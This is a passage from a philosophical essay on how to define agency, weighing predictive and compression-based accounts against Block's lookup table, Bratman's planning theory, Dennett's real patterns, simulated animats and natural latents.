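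Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, accepts that the machine is logically possible but calculates how weak an assumption is enough to rule it out. The table needs an entry for every series of questions, so its size doubles with each extra bit of information in the questions. Shieber estimates that the universe can store at most 10¹²⁰ bits, and raises this to 10²⁰⁰ to be safe. The base-2 logarithm of 10²⁰⁰ is a little under 670, and English carries about one bit per character. A table as large as the universe could therefore cover only about 670 characters of questions, or 140 words, which take less than a minute to say. Shieber's later calculation, summarised in *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), reduces this to a few seconds.

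The judge can't try every possible conversation, but a random sample is enough. By Shieber's formula, a machine that responds sensibly in fewer than half of all possible conversations has a chance below one in 10²⁷ of responding sensibly in more than three quarters of 1,000 randomly chosen ones. So anyone who assumes the machine fits inside the universe can learn from its behaviour that it isn't relying on a table.

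A limit on size may not exclude everything Block wants to exclude. He also imagines a computer that works out what a person would type by calculating the paths of all the particles in her body. It solves the same equations over and over, so longer conversations need not require a vastly larger machine. Block thinks this computer is not intelligent either, though I find that much less obvious than for the table.

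Another reply is to let the observer look inside and reject any system that merely retrieves stored answers. Block says that anyone who adds a condition on internal processing has conceded his point that behaviour alone cannot settle whether something is intelligent. He is right, but a definition of agency could require a system to work out its responses without requiring it to intend anything. Block says only that the table lacks a certain "richness" of processing, and he accepts that Martians could be intelligent even if they processed information very differently from humans.

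McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, doubts that looking inside the machine would show that it has no mental states. Suppose cognitive scientists could write a program that models a human mind. A computer could automatically turn the program into a table by working out its reply at every turn of every conversation the judge could have with it in an hour. (McDermott counts about 10³⁶⁷ possible remarks per turn.) If the program believed that its husband's name was Herb, that belief would be spread across a vast number of the table's stored replies. McDermott argues that anyone who attributes mental states to the program should also attribute them to the table. Block could answer that all the thinking took place while the computer was building the table.

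*Behaviorism and psychologism* locates the fault in the machine's linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes. If that is correct, a definition based on behaviour could exclude the machine without examining those processes.

### Plans and commitment

A forecaster who knows what a person wants may still not know what she has decided to do. Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, argues that intentions are distinct from desires and beliefs because they form part of plans. Someone who knows she doesn't have time both to play basketball and to finish a paper today can reasonably want to do both, but she can't reasonably intend to. Forming an intention settles the choice, sometimes between equally attractive options, so she can organise the rest of her day around it.

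*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) turns this idea into a design for an agent with limited time to think. It describes commitment by what a plan does in later reasoning. If a woman has decided to read a certain book today, her plan raises a further problem, such as whether to borrow the book from the library or buy it. The plan also filters out conflicting options, so if she has decided to pay for the book in cash, she will not consider spending all her cash on lunch. She tends not to reconsider the plan, though a separate mechanism reopens the question when something important enough comes up.

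This design sometimes leads to worse choices. The agent may pass over an option she would have preferred if she had thought about it, because it conflicts with her plan and doesn't trigger the override. Someone who predicts her behavior only from her goals will wrongly expect her to take the better option.

The obvious reply is to include her decision in the description. Suppose the library and the bookshop are equally good for getting the book, and she picks one in the morning on a whim. A forecaster who knows only her goal gives each a probability of 1/2, which leaves one bit of uncertainty. If she keeps to her decision nine times out of ten, a forecaster who also knows the decision has only H(0.9), or about 0.47 bits, of uncertainty. Leaving out the decision therefore adds 0.53 bits of uncertainty, so a description with predictive sufficiency has to include it.

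Predicting where she will go is not enough to show that this state is a commitment, since a boulder rolling to the left is also in a state that predicts where it will end up. But the woman will look up the opening hours, turn down an invitation that clashes with her trip, and try another library if the first one is closed. If she finds the book on her desk, she will abandon the plan. A forecaster can check for this pattern without first deciding whether the state producing it is an intention. Bratman and colleagues' account makes this fairly easy, because it already describes plans by their roles.

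A state with all these roles may simply be an intention. But a definition of agency can allow some agents to have such states without requiring them of every agent, including the bacterium, which doesn't need a plan to swim towards sugar.

The restatement does leave out a norm. Bratman thinks a person with inconsistent intentions is open to criticism, whereas a forecaster can say only that people usually avoid such intentions. *Rational Planning Agency* lists consistency, coherence between means and ends, and stability over time as norms of planning, and asks why they should count as norms of rationality. This question matters for judging planners, but it isn't clear that something must be open to such criticism to be an agent.

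Bratman also argues that a person can do something intentionally without intending to do it. He imagines playing two difficult video games at once, one with each hand, and trying to hit a target in each. He knows the games are linked so that he cannot hit both targets, but trying for both improves his chance of hitting one. If he hits the first target through skill, he hits it intentionally. But if he intended to hit the first target, he also intended to hit the second, because he was trying equally hard for both. He would then have two intentions that he knew were incompatible, which would be irrational, although his strategy is sensible. Bratman concludes that to do something intentionally, one must intend something, but not necessarily the thing one does.

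### Seven biscuits and the plane to London

Descriptions in terms of intentions and beliefs can also draw finer distinctions than many predictive theories do. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* points out that someone can believe that a jar holds seven biscuits without believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49. The paper's own framework can't represent this difference because it treats a belief as an imagined environment, and a jar with seven biscuits is the same environment however one describes the number.

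Suppose the jar has a combination lock that opens with the square of the number of biscuits inside. An ideal agent who knew this and that there were seven biscuits would enter 49 at once. A child who had just learned about squares might take a while, or might enter 14. The paper connects the form in which someone holds a belief with information processing, and suggests that a theory needs both to account for such delays and errors. Including both would take a good deal of extra mathematics. But the connection also means that the difference between the two beliefs can affect behaviour, so a forecaster who wants to predict the child's mistakes has a reason to include that difference.

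In an example from Davidson, a man who wants to go to London, England, boards a plane marked "London" that is going to London, Ontario. He intentionally boards the plane marked "London", but he doesn't intentionally board a plane to Ontario, although it is the same plane. A forecaster who thinks the man wants to go to Ontario will correctly predict that he boards, but will be surprised when the man hears the destination announced and tries to get off.

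Some differences in content may never affect behaviour. Two people might give the same answers, with the same delays and mistakes, in every possible situation, and still believe different things. A predictive theory would have to treat their beliefs as the same. Even if this is a mistake, both people are agents, so the theory would be wrong about what they think, not about whether they can act.

### Two simulated animals

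*A Tale of Two Animats* (Albantakis, 2017) compares simulated animals, or animats, that do the same task equally well but have different internal structures. Blocks fall through a small grid, and an animat moves left or right to catch blocks of size 1 and avoid blocks of size 3. Each animat's brain is a simple network of on-off elements, with up to two sensors, two motors and four hidden elements between them. The brains start with no connections and evolve through random mutation and selection over 60,000 generations. Of 50 separate populations, 13 produced animats that never made a mistake.

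One of the successful brains is feedforward, meaning that signals pass from the sensors towards the motors and never return. In another, two hidden elements send signals to each other. Albantakis analyses both brains using integrated information theory, which uses a quantity called Φ (phi) to measure, roughly, how much the parts of a system constrain one another. Φ is calculated from what would be lost if the system were divided in the least damaging way. It is zero for the feedforward brain and positive for the pair of hidden elements in the other.

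According to Albantakis, the pair forms a unified entity with its own boundary, while the feedforward brain is only a series of switches that an observer has grouped together. Yet the behaviour of both animats perfectly fits the goal of catching small blocks and avoiding large ones. She concludes that we cannot infer agency from apparently goal-directed behaviour, and that we have to know what a system is as well as what it does.

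The experiment shows that equally successful animats can differ in structure. The conclusion about agency needs the further premise that an agent must be integrated in the sense that Φ measures, and a defender of predictive definitions can reject that premise. The experiment also doesn't support the claim that agency requires intentions. Albantakis says that even integrated animats are a long way from having intrinsic goals and intentions.

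A predictive definition might not count either animat as an agent. Two hidden elements are enough to solve the task. In a brain of that size, each hidden element and each motor can respond only to the two sensors and the two hidden elements. A table of 2⁴ = 16 one-bit entries describes how each one responds, so 64 bits describe both hidden elements and both motors. It would be hard to describe the animats much more briefly by their goal, so comparing the two descriptions could easily classify both animats as devices.

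Different tasks might also distinguish the brains. In a feedforward brain, each input stops having any effect after a fixed number of steps, while a loop can preserve a trace of it for longer. In the original task, 6 of the 13 successful populations developed loops. When the animats had to catch blocks of sizes 3 and 6 and avoid those of sizes 4 and 5, a task that requires more memory, they evolved more integrated brains. Albantakis notes that a feedforward brain could in principle do any task with enough elements and time, but an integrated brain needs fewer elements. As with Block's table, we can infer more about internal structure from behaviour when size is limited.

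### Agents without intentions

Requiring intentions would exclude many systems that seem to act. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe agency as a set of capacities that systems can have to different degrees, including representing their surroundings, pursuing goals, planning and learning from feedback. A sponge larva has only the beginnings of a nervous system and cannot plan, but it swims towards light, dodges immediate threats and finds a suitable place to settle on a reef. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that it is a limited kind of agent. They contrast it with a grain of sand that might drift along the same path without using information or energy to get anywhere.

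Someone who thinks that all agents have intentions could deny that the larva is an agent, or could say that it has intentions that involve no plan, choice or awareness. Denying that the larva is an agent excludes bacteria too, and needs some justification beyond the fact that humans have intentions. Saying that it has such minimal intentions adds little to the claim that a goal predicts what it does.

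O'Brien uses two examples to show how much the word "intentional" can cover. The cat gives up on a pigeon when a dog appears because fear makes it retreat. It doesn't think of the dog as a reason to retreat or choose between options. A hungry child reaches for an apple, but when her friend protests, she thinks that the apple belongs to her friend and that taking it would be wrong, and she decides to leave it. O'Brien suggests that the cat and the child could both be intentional agents, with the child in a narrower group within that category.

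O'Brien's conditions for the wider category include flexible behaviour, desires, the ability to revise information rationally, and some independence from desires that come from biology or a designer. The larva probably fails several of these. But they are conditions for being an intentional agent, and she acknowledges that some philosophers count creatures simpler than bees as agents.

Groups are difficult for a different reason. Chai and Railton note that an organised group of agents can itself be an agent. Suppose a firm adopts a budget. The budget rules out some later purchases, leaves managers to work out how to meet its targets, and stays in force until something serious happens, so it plays most of the roles that Bratman and colleagues give to plans. Yet every manager may privately dislike the budget and intend only to keep her job. Saying that the firm intends to meet its targets seems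 to mean only that its procedures work in this way. But if the real intentions all belong to the employees, intentions do not explain why it is useful to predict the firm as a single agent.

Responsibility requires more than any of these cases provide. The child with the apple, unlike the cat and the larva, can recognise that she might deserve criticism. O'Brien separates intentional agents from morally responsible ones because children, some animals and adults acting under duress can all act intentionally without being fully responsible. A forecaster might predict that the child will hesitate, and even that she will feel guilty if she takes the apple, but predicting these things does not establish whether she would deserve blame.

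Bratman thinks that people's interest in responsibility also affects which actions they call intentional, without changing what the person acting had in mind. If so, the line between intentional and unintentional actions depends partly on how people praise and blame each other. They don't praise or blame bacteria, so we shouldn't expect a definition of agency that covers bacteria to draw that line.

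## Judging whether the answer depends on who is predicting

People predict a stockbroker by what he wants because nobody can follow every particle in his body. The philosopher Robert Nozick based an objection on this, which Dennett discusses in *True Believers*. Suppose Martians could calculate the path of every particle on Wall Street. They could predict the closing Dow Jones average days in advance without thinking of anybody as wanting to buy or sell, just as engineers can predict a thermostat without thinking of it as wanting anything. If being an agent only means being easiest to predict from a goal, then people are agents for each other but not for the Martians.

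Dennett thought it would be intolerable if something counted as a believer for one observer but not for a cleverer one. He answers that the cleverer observer would be missing something objective. Suppose Martians watch a broker order 500 shares of General Motors by telephone, and predict every movement of his fingers and vocal cords. A vast number of other movements, including those of other brokers, would have had the same effect on the market. A Martian who doesn't see this has overlooked a real pattern, like someone who studies one spark plug without realising that differently built ones would fit the same socket.

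The Martians could discover this pattern by calculating what would have happened if the broker had moved differently. If they grouped all the movements that lead to the same future for the market, they would rediscover the order for 500 shares. Rosas and colleagues use this method to group fine-grained pasts by what they imply for a coarse future, and the result doesn't depend on how clever the Martians are. But the same method would also find the pressure of a gas, so it shows only that the order is a good abstraction, not that the broker is an agent.

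Dennett's second example comes closer to showing that. A human and a Martian both hear Mrs Gardner answer the telephone. Her husband will be home within the hour with his boss for dinner, and she asks him to buy wine on the way. The human predicts that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but it has to calculate many things first, including how the car will brake to avoid a collision five miles away, so the human's success without these calculations looks like magic to it.

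A member of Dennett's audience pointed out that the Martian could also have calculated what the human would predict. Dennett replied that the Martian would still be baffled that someone with so little information was right. He also noted that a Martian who makes bets must think of itself as having beliefs and desires, so it already has the concepts it fails to apply to people.

Nozick's objection succeeds if "easiest to predict" means needing the least calculation, because calculation takes the Martians no effort. If it means having the shortest description, their faster calculation makes no difference. The positions of all the particles in a broker take far more bits to write down than his aims do, whoever is writing. Orseau and colleagues' basic comparison of goals with mechanisms would therefore give the Martians the same result as it gives us, if they used the same programming language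 and record of behaviour.

### What makes a pattern real

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) explains what he thinks the Martians miss. He printed several rectangles of 900 dots, each showing five black bars on a white background, and added different amounts of random noise. Sending a rectangle dot by dot takes 900 bits. According to Dennett, the data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than this, whether or not anyone ever thinks of that description.

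For instance, one can describe the bars and then correct the dots that are wrong. If a fraction p of the dots are wrong, an efficient code needs about 900 × H(p) bits for the corrections, plus a short description of the bars:

- 1% wrong: about 73 bits.
- 25% wrong: about 730 bits.
- 50% wrong: 900 bits, so describing the bars saves nothing.

In the last case, the rectangle no longer contains the pattern, even though the printing program started with perfect bars. Whether a pattern is present depends on the data, not on how they were produced. By this standard, a machine whose designer meant it to pursue a goal shows no pattern of pursuing that goal if it behaves so erratically that referring to the goal doesn't help describe its behaviour.

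Dennett's criterion applies to one particular set of data. The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* points out that reproducing only the statistics of a process is a different task. A long series of coin tosses has no shorter description, but one can model the process by tossing another coin. This is why a fair coin has the simplest possible ε-machine.

In the Game of Life, anyone can predict as the Martian does, since one simple rule determines the future of every cell and nothing is hidden. Gliders and other small patterns can form a general-purpose computer, and Dennett imagines one that plays chess and might occupy around 10¹³ cells. Someone who recognises it as a chess player can predict its next move by looking for a good one, instead of calculating the states of trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps. This prediction can fail if the program plays badly or stray debris breaks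 the machine.

In this example, the goal mainly reduces the calculation needed. The starting grid and the rule already describe everything that follows, far more briefly than a list of every cell at every step, and the goal of winning adds nothing to that description. But if the data are only the moves played, the goal can also shorten their description. So whether the chess player counts as a real pattern by Dennett's standard depends partly on which data one wants to describe.

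An observer also needs a key that specifies which arrangements of cells stand for which moves. With a long enough key, one could read a game of chess into the vibrations of a stone, but the key would have to contain the whole game, so it would be as long as the game. Millhouse (2021) proposes to assess patterns by how difficult it is to interpret a system as having them, and argues that a short program is enough for the genuine cases. The philosopher Manolo Martínez and a co-author derive a criterion from a related quantity, conditional Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces one thing when given another.

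Two people can also find different real patterns in the same data. Dennett imagines Jones and Brown betting on what a woman called Ella will do, each using a different account of her beliefs and desires. They usually agree, but sometimes one expects her to order steak and the other expects lobster. Each wins some of these bets, and both do much better than chance. Neither can improve his account by studying his mistakes, which look like noise to him. Dennett thinks there may be no further fact about which account describes her real beliefs, and that the choice between them is up to the observer.

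Davidson compared rival interpretations of a person to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which describe the same temperatures in different numbers. Dennett objects that Brown and Jones make different predictions, whereas the readings of two correct thermometers never conflict. *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979) makes the related point that concepts such as belief have meaning only in approximate theories, so it is a mistake to require that they apply clearly in every possible state of the world.

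Brown and Jones disagree about what Ella wants, but both treat her as an agent. It would be a more serious problem for a definition of agency if a description with a goal and one without were equally good but made different mistakes. Dennett's reasoning would then suggest that nothing settles whether the system is an agent. This seems acceptable for thermostats, and it is unlikely to happen with people, because their behaviour is so varied that no known description without goals is nearly as good as one with them.

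### Agency relative to a frame

Abel and colleagues go further than Dennett and argue that every judgement of agency depends on a frame. They take their definition of an agent mainly from Barandiaran and colleagues, and claim that each of its four parts requires a choice:

- The boundary. The same system usually has several plausible boundaries, as with Bohr's stick.
- The source of action. A bird flaps its own wings, whereas a wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it did not start the movement. But what a causal model identifies as the source depends on its variables, as with the thermometer and its blueprint.
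- The goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees fits the goal of setting it to 20 degrees, so one needs a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful.
- Adaptivity. A policy that always responds to the same input in the same way is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change.

Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical. They leave to future work a mathematical definition of a frame and a proof that agency depends on one. Their examples show that changing the frame can change the answer, but not that all frames are equally good. They call the choice of frame arbitrary, but also suggest that one might select frames by how well they predict or explain. If that worked, the choice would no longer be arbitrary, though it would still depend on what one wanted to predict.

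In a footnote, Kagan and colleagues object that this view makes agency a property of a perspective, and so no longer an objective feature of a system. This is a reason to dislike the conclusion, but it doesn't identify an error in the argument. Judgements of agency could also depend on a perspective without being subjective, just as a passenger sitting on a train has a speed of zero relative to the train and perhaps 100 kilometres per hour relative to the track, and anyone can check both figures.

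Someone who knows the passenger's speed relative to the train, and the train's speed, can calculate her speed relative to the track. Abel and colleagues' account has no similar rule for working out from one frame whether a system will count as an agent in another. Kagan and colleagues' account doesn't avoid the problem either, since its classes depend on how one separates a system's rule from its state.

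Hallgren (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, applies a similar view to whole fields of research. A slime mould is a single-celled organism that can find the shortest route through a maze to food. If researchers cut that route, it soon finds the next best. A control theorist might model each tube of the organism by the equation

dρᵢ/dt = α(ρᵢ* − ρᵢ) + β Σ(ρⱼ − ρᵢ),

where ρᵢ is the density of material in tube i, ρᵢ* is a target density related to the nutrients available, and the sum covers the tubes connected to it. The first term moves the density towards its target, and the second evens out differences between neighbouring tubes. Each tube has a target, but the equation doesn't mention getting through the maze. A developmental biologist would see a clear case of behaviour directed at a goal, and a computer scientist an optimisation procedure without real agency.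 A cognitive scientist would probably deny that the slime mould is an agent, because it has no working memory and does not represent its goal.

Hallgren concludes that terms such as "agent" and "memory" belong to models that researchers choose because the models compress behaviour usefully, rather than naming inherent properties that researchers discover. But the four models make different predictions. The control theorist's model implies that the slime mould will not learn from one trial to the next, while the biologist expects it to respond to new challenges in ways that simple feedback would not produce. According to Hallgren, different models succeed in different settings. Researchers are free to choose their question, and an experiment can then show which model works best for it. This is close to Dennett's view that we can choose a stance freely, but whether it succeeds is an objective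 matter.

The fields also have more in common than the example suggests. Hallgren's illustrative table shows which features models in six fields need to predict well. Only two of the listed features, goals and limited computing power, are necessary in all six. Strategic reasoning is necessary in three, and the ability to model other minds in only one.

### The value of one bit about a goal

One can also keep the predictor in the definition and measure how an agent looks to that particular predictor. Audere's *Relative Abstracted Agency* describes a range of strategies the predictor can use to predict a target. At one end, the predictor considers what the target wants and hardly thinks about how the target will get it. For example, an amateur can predict that Magnus Carlsen will beat him at chess even if he can't foresee any of Carlsen's moves. At the other end, the predictor simulates the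 target in full detail. In between, it might ask what it would do in the target's place, allow for the target's known weaknesses, or treat the target as a simple machine.

Audere then defines a measure. Suppose the predictor can have a true answer to one yes-or-no question. Let TERM be the value to the predictor of the best question about the target's goal, and SIM the value of the best question about its physical state. The target's relative abstracted agency is

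TERM / SIM.

For a human predictor, Audere expects this ratio to be below one for a rock and above one for a superintelligent AI.

Suppose, with made-up figures, that a cat stands in a hall between a bowl of fish and a bowl of chicken. A predictor wins £1 for guessing which bowl it will eat from. With no information, each bowl is equally likely, so a guess is worth £0.50 on average. The cat chooses the food it prefers nine times out of ten, and starts out facing the bowl it will choose six times out of ten. If these are the best questions available, then:

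- TERM, the value of learning which food it prefers: £0.90 − £0.50 = £0.40.
- SIM, the value of learning which way it is facing: £0.60 − £0.50 = £0.10.
- Relative abstracted agency: 0.40 / 0.10 = 4.

A second predictor bets on the direction of the cat's first step. The way the cat is facing predicts this correctly nine times out of ten, and its preference only six times, so the ratio is 1/4. The same cat at the same moment is much more of an agent for the first predictor than for the second. A Martian already knows what the cat will do, so neither answer improves its prediction. The ratio is then zero divided by zero, which doesn't determine whether the cat is an agent for the Martian.

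A commenter asked how to separate questions about a target's goal from questions about its physical state. This is a serious problem because the predictor can choose any question. The cat's preference presumably depends on its brain, so the first predictor could ask whether the brain is in one of the states that go with preferring fish. This question about the cat's physical state is worth £0.40, as much as the question about its goal, so the ratio can be at most one. If the cat's physical state determines which bowl it will choose, the predictor could ask whether the cat is in one of the states that lead to the fish. That answer is worth £0.50, which lowers the ratio to 0.8. By the same reasoning, even a superintelligent AI could never score above one.

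The commenter reported that Audere had suggested limiting the relative complexity of the two kinds of question. This could help, because a question about which brain states go with preferring fish is short in English but would be enormously long if it listed the states particle by particle. But someone would still have to choose a language for measuring complexity, and a language with a short word for "prefers fish" would bring the problem back.

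### Abstractions that different predictors share

Who is predicting would matter less if most predictors ended up using the same abstractions. *Natural Abstractions*, a summary and critique of John Wentworth's research, calls this idea the natural abstraction hypothesis. Wentworth's explanation is that most details of a thing make no detectable difference far away from it. Collisions in a gas soon scramble any trace of a particular molecule's motion, but at equilibrium you can infer the temperature at one end from the temperature at the other. Anything that needs to predict distant events therefore has a reason to keep track of the few details that matter there. The AXRP interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022) presents this work as part of a plan to understand agency, with bacteria and financial markets among its examples.

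Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give a precise version. A latent variable is something a predictor does not observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them by different latent variables. Alice's latent variable Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: given Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so Λ accounts for everything they reveal about each other.
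- Redundancy: one can work out Λ from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium approximately meets both conditions for two well-separated regions. An observer can measure the temperature from either region, and once they know it, the molecules in one region provide almost no further information about those in the other.

In the main theorem, Alice's and Bob's latent variables both satisfy mediation. Alice can then guarantee that hers is a function of Bob's if and only if hers is natural. To see why naturalness is sufficient, let Λ be Alice's variable and suppose Λ = f(X₁) = g(X₂), as redundancy requires. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are independent given Bob's variable, so f(X₁) and g(X₂) are too. But both are equal to Λ, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it does not vary. Λ therefore has only one possible value once we know Bob's variable, which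 makes it a function of Bob's variable.

For the other direction, Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent variable, since X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent once X₁ is known. He could also use X₂. If Alice's variable has to be a function of Bob's in both cases, it must be computable from either observation alone, which is the redundancy condition.

The argument also works approximately. Suppose Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and wants to know which side came up more often in the first batch. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, seeing the second batch leaves her with an average uncertainty of only 0.058 bits. By the theorem, knowing the bias would leave at most about 0.12 bits. But natural latents don't always exist. An earlier post, *Natural Latents: The Math*, notes that there is no good one for two single flips of such a coin, because one flip reveals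 too little about the bias.

These results still depend on a choice of variables, since Alice and Bob have to agree on what X₁ and X₂ are. They may find a woman's lasting aims and habits if they compare what she does on Monday with what she does on Tuesday, but only that she is tying her shoelaces if they compare the movements of her left and right hands at one moment. The theorem also requires them to make the same predictions about the observations, so it doesn't cover a human and a Martian who has measured every particle.

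Wentworth and Lorell do not show that agents or their goals are natural latents. Their examples include gases, dice, coins and the colour of a bicycle in a photograph. For an example involving a goal, suppose a factory makes chess machines, half of which try to win and half of which try to lose. Each machine also has a favourite first move, which is equally likely to be either of two moves whatever its goal. Now compare two games in which the same machine moves first, and suppose the machine's goal is clear from either game.

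The goal then meets the redundancy condition but not mediation. Even if we know that a machine's goal is to win, we can still infer its first move in one game from its first move in the other, which is one bit that the goal doesn't explain. If the games have nothing else in common, the goal and the favourite move together form a natural latent. But the two conditions don't indicate which part of that latent is the goal and which is a habit.

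Things that are not agents have natural latents too. Wentworth and Lorell point out that if part of a system's state almost certainly stays the same while the rest gets scrambled, the unchanged part should be an approximate natural latent between the earlier and later states. The position of a stone that never moves is an example. So we can't use natural latents to distinguish agents from other systems, though they might help explain why different predictors attribute the same goal to something they already treat as an agent.

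### An abstraction for whom?

The approach may also be circular. An abstraction leaves out details that don't matter, which seems to require somebody to whom they don't matter. If that somebody has to be an agent, we need to know what an agent is before we can define one by abstraction.

A purely statistical definition of sufficiency avoids this circle. A causal state is defined only by probabilities, without reference to anyone who wants to know the future. In the heating system with equally strong burners, knowing which burner is on adds nothing to a forecast of the temperature, whether or not anyone makes one.

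If the probabilities are somebody's degrees of belief, the definition again depends on a believer. They could instead be the frequencies of outcomes when a process runs many times. But in the Game of Life, the present grid determines every later grid, so all the probabilities are zero or one until someone specifies how often each starting grid occurs. Someone also has to specify which variables to consider.

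These choices make sufficiency relative but not circular, because we can define a description as sufficient relative to certain variables and frequencies without mentioning who chose them. Similarly, a train has a speed relative to the track even if nobody is standing there.

The same is true of the comparison between goals and mechanisms. Orseau and colleagues' agent and device mixtures are weighted sums, which a computer with no goals of its own could in principle calculate for a simple case like their grid world. In relative abstracted agency, however, the value of an answer depends on what the predictor wants, and Audere explicitly treats the predictor as an agent. The measure can still describe how one agent models another, but it would be circular as a definition of agency.

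Making the choices explicit doesn't ensure that they are sensible. Dennett defines his "lost sock center" as the centre of the smallest sphere that contains every sock he has ever lost. The definition is exact, but it is hard to imagine a use for this point. The obvious reason to exclude such variables is that they are useless, but anyone who gives that reason has to specify who they are useless to.

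One answer is to specify the predictor by what it can detect, how many bits it can store and how many calculations it can carry out per second, without calling it an agent. People and some machines would fit such a description, and the Martians would not. Whether a system is an agent relative to that predictor would then have a definite answer, which even a Martian could work out.
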